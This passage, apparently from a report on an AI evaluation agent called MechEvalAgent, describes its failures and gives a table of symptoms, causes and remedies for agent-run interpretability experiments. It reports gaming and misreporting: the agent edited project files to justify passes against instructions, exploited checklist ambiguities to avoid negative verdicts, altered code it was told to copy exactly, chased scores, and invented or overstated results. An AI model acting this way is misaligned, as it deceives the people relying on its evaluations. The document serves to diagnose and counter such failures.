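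MechEvalAgent has faults common to agents. In early runs it sometimes edited the project's files to justify a pass, although it had been told not to. Stricter instructions and file restrictions mostly stopped this. It also tended to avoid negative judgements by using ambiguities in the checklist. When asked to copy and rerun code exactly, it occasionally altered the copy. It is best used to find problems with little effort before a person reads the report.

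### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom in the report | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Steering works, but only at high strength | The edit pushes the model outside its natural range | Install and remove values taken from real prompts |
| Every hypothesis passes | The tests can't fail, or rival explanations pass them too | Require a refuting result in writing before each run |
| The score rises while experiments stop | Score chasing | Hide the score during the run |
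| The chosen feature is strongly active on a control | The agent misread its own measurement | Apply a fixed numerical rule, or have a different model read the data |
| A conclusion follows a string of code errors | The validation never ran | Mark the claim untested and keep the failed runs visible |
| The answer matches a famous paper | The driving model may remember the finding | Rename the components, or swap their data |
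| A rerun names a different top feature | Near ties, or too few prompts | Report the whole group, over several samples |
| The summary cites a result that isn't in the log | The agent invented or overstated it | Link every claim to the code and output behind it |
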